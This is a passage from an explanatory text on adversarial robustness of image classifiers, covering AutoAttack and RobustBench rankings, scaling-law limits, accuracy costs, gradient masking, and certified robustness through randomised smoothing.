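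The result also held up. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the networks. Three years later, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original figure.

### AutoAttack and the ranking

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with large steps, halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, and continue from the best image found so far. One uses the ordinary training loss, and the other uses the rescaled logit gap described earlier and targets up to nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradient. It tries random changes, keeps those that bring the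 scores closer to a wrong answer, and stops after 5,000 queries. The settings are fixed, so a defender cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the network's original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It lists 98 CIFAR-10 networks for the budget of 8/255, and Mądry and colleagues' network is now 79th. The entries below show how results improved.

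| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD on the standard training images | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the improvement came from extra data. The 2020 entry's architecture reached only 57.14% when trained without the extra photographs.

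The 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also put it first in June. This suggests that progress has slowed, although a ranking includes only what people submit to it.

The second entry shows the risk of relying on AutoAttack alone, because its apparent gain came from a weakness in that test. It adds to the leading network an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small deviations of the inner features from their averages. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack with BPDA, which replaces the operation's gradient with an approximation, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the score without MeanSparse. Apparent gains from MeanSparse also disappeared under BPDA for another CIFAR-10 network (68.94% with MeanSparse, 71.07% without) and in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100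 classes (42.25% with, 42.66% without).

RobustBench tries to limit such cases. According to the project's description, it excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop, because such defences often only hinder gradient attacks. It also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders and ranks each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

### How far more data and computation can go

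The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It was trained on 500 million images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. By the rule of thumb that the researchers use, a language model with 7 billion weights takes about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train.

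To estimate what more resources would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains. Even with perfect synthetic images, the fitted $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

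The formula was useful at testable scales. It indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training set, and a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59%, nearly a percentage point more, with about the same computation. But by the same formula, getting close to 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. That is roughly a billion times the computation behind the current record, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes that training methods stay the same.

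Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack changed what the picture shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, reviewed the 2,629 attacked test images that the network misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, an attack had made a horse look like another animal.

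If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit. That agreement may be partly luck, because the sample was only three people from one laboratory and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. Still, the invalid images weaken the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class. They explain at most 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error, and without them its robust accuracy is 79.49%.

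### What robustness costs

Mądry and colleagues' architecture classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 networks from RobustBench. Where the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture was available, the average differences were as follows.

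| Dataset and budget | Loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity of 4/255 | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity of 8/255 | 13.96 |

The best robust networks lose less accuracy on clean images, but how much less depends on which ordinary network they are compared with. In the RobustBench table, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% and the leading robust one about one point less, but the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifier that Bunzel found scores 99.5%, so the robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. A defender who expects few attacks may well prefer the ordinary classifier.

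Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, repeating the inflated robust accuracy of 75.28% from AutoAttack. Using that figure hardly affects the clean accuracies.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, not counting the extra computation for larger networks and datasets. Training for longer can also do harm, because adversarial training can cause the same overfitting that Lee and Chung found in distilled students.

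### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training protects a network against the changes it was trained on, but the protection weakens quickly beyond them. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a budget of 0.3, kept most of its accuracy up to that limit, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it. Training with a larger budget does not easily fix this. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD. Accuracy is 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where guessing would give 10%.

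A network can also be robust under one distance limit and weak under another, because each limit allows changes that the other forbids. An L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by half the brightness range, which is about 16 times the L-infinity limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, which is well above the L2 limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues that a score for one kind of distance can hide failures under the others, so its testing tool attacks networks from the RobustBench ranking under three kinds.

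### When adversarial training masks gradients

Training on the fast gradient sign method takes less computation than training on a ten-step attack because it needs only one step. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way had no robustness against PGD when larger perturbations were allowed. For each image, the single-step attack produces only one altered version, at a corner of the allowed box. The network can learn to handle that corner, or bend the loss near the clean image so that the gradient points to a harmless corner, and leave the rest of the box unprotected. This explanation fits the earlier result by Papernot and colleagues that, after single-step training, examples from a substitute model fooled the network almost four times as often as a direct attack.

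Single-step training can work with precautions. A RobustBench entry that adds a random shift before the step reaches 43.21%, within a point of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network. But the method can still fail at larger perturbations. In the CIFAR-100 results from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement*, N-FGSM, a single-step method with added noise, scores 22.68% at 8/255, compared with 23.78% for ten-step training. At 32/255 it scores 0.00%, a collapse researchers call catastrophic overfitting, while ten-step training scores 4.13%. The paper proposes an extra loss term to prevent this collapse, which raises the score at 32/255 to 3.46%.

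Other variants of adversarial training can also look much stronger than they are, as Croce and Hein's results for four of them show. All figures are percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The middle columns give accuracy against the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack.

| Method | Originally reported | PGD, training loss | PGD, rescaled logit gap | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
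| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 29.35 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 34.22 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 |

All four variants had appeared to beat the original method by at least ten points, but they turned out to be worse. Changing the attack's loss lowers their accuracy by more than 20 points, but lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only half a point. Defensive distillation had the same symptom, since attacks on it failed with the usual loss and worked with the logit gap. The cause may be different, because a loss can be a poor guide for an attack without rounding to zero. Unlike the distilled networks, the four variants keep roughly a third of their accuracy under attack.

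Even Mądry and colleagues' original MNIST network shows a trace of the problem. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy to 88.56%, while the better gradient attacks lowered it only to 90.57%. Such an attack should not beat one with full access to the network. The difference is small, but it casts some doubt on their finding that the network also resists large L2 changes, because they tested this only with PGD, a gradient attack.

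*Clustering Training for Robustness*, a method near the bottom of the RobustBench table, has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. A method's name is therefore no evidence that it is robust. Any new form of robust training needs the same adaptive tests as a defence that transforms its input.

### Proving robustness with noise

All the figures so far are upper limits on robustness, which a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier that stays accurate under random noise into one that is provably robust in L2. To classify an image $x$, the defender makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

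Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner for every image within the L2 distance

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a certain value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with a probability of 90%. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is

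$$r = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.$$

A simple case with two classes and a flat boundary at distance $r$ from the image shows where the formula comes from. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise toward it exceeds $r$, so $p_A = \Phi(r/\sigma)$ and $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. An attacker who moves the image straight to the boundary, a distance of $r$, ties the vote. This distance agrees with the general formula because $p_B = 1-p_A$ and $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A) = -\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. A flat boundary is also the worst case, since with any other boundary that gives the same probabilities, an attacker must move the image at least as far to change the vote.

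The proof depends only on the network's votes, so it holds regardless of whether the gradients are useful or which attack someone invents next.

The defender has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty, and certifying a large radius takes many runs of the model. If the model assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma=0.5$. With 100,000 copies, all assigned to the same class, the radius is only 1.91.

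More noise enlarges the radius only if the network can still recognise the image. Doubling $\sigma$ to 1 doubles the radius to 1.28 if $p_A$ stays at 0.9, but leaves it at 0.64 if $p_A$ drops to 0.74. The defender therefore has to train the network on noisy images or clean the copies with a separate denoising network before classifying them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed networks. It also reports that adding adversarial training to smoothing produced larger certified radii than noise alone.

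### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a claim that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within a certain L2 distance, or radius, of one image. The answer may still be wrong, and every new image needs its own vote. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct answer and a large enough radius. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. The other 51% were either misclassified or had too small a radius, though an attacker might not be able to fool the network on all of them.

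An L2 distance of 0.5 is small for a large photograph. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 pixel image by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, produces an L2 distance of about 6.1, twelve times the certified one. For a CIFAR-10 image, a certified radius of 0.64 covers a change of almost 3/255 to every value, compared with the usual budget of 8/255. Gaussian noise directly certifies only L2 distances, and a patch or a rotation of the image can easily exceed them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still described randomised smoothing as the state of the art for certified L2 robustness.

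Other methods prove robustness in L-infinity by calculating limits on how much each layer's outputs can change. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists one such network that is provably robust on 32.24% of test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and its robust accuracy is less than half that of the best adversarially trained network, which has no proof.

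On MNIST, training for provable robustness lowers accuracy much less. Croce and Hein tested a network trained this way at a budget of 0.3. It had a clean accuracy of 98.38% and was proven robust on 93.32% of test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, the highest of the nine MNIST networks they tested, including those trained only to resist attacks.
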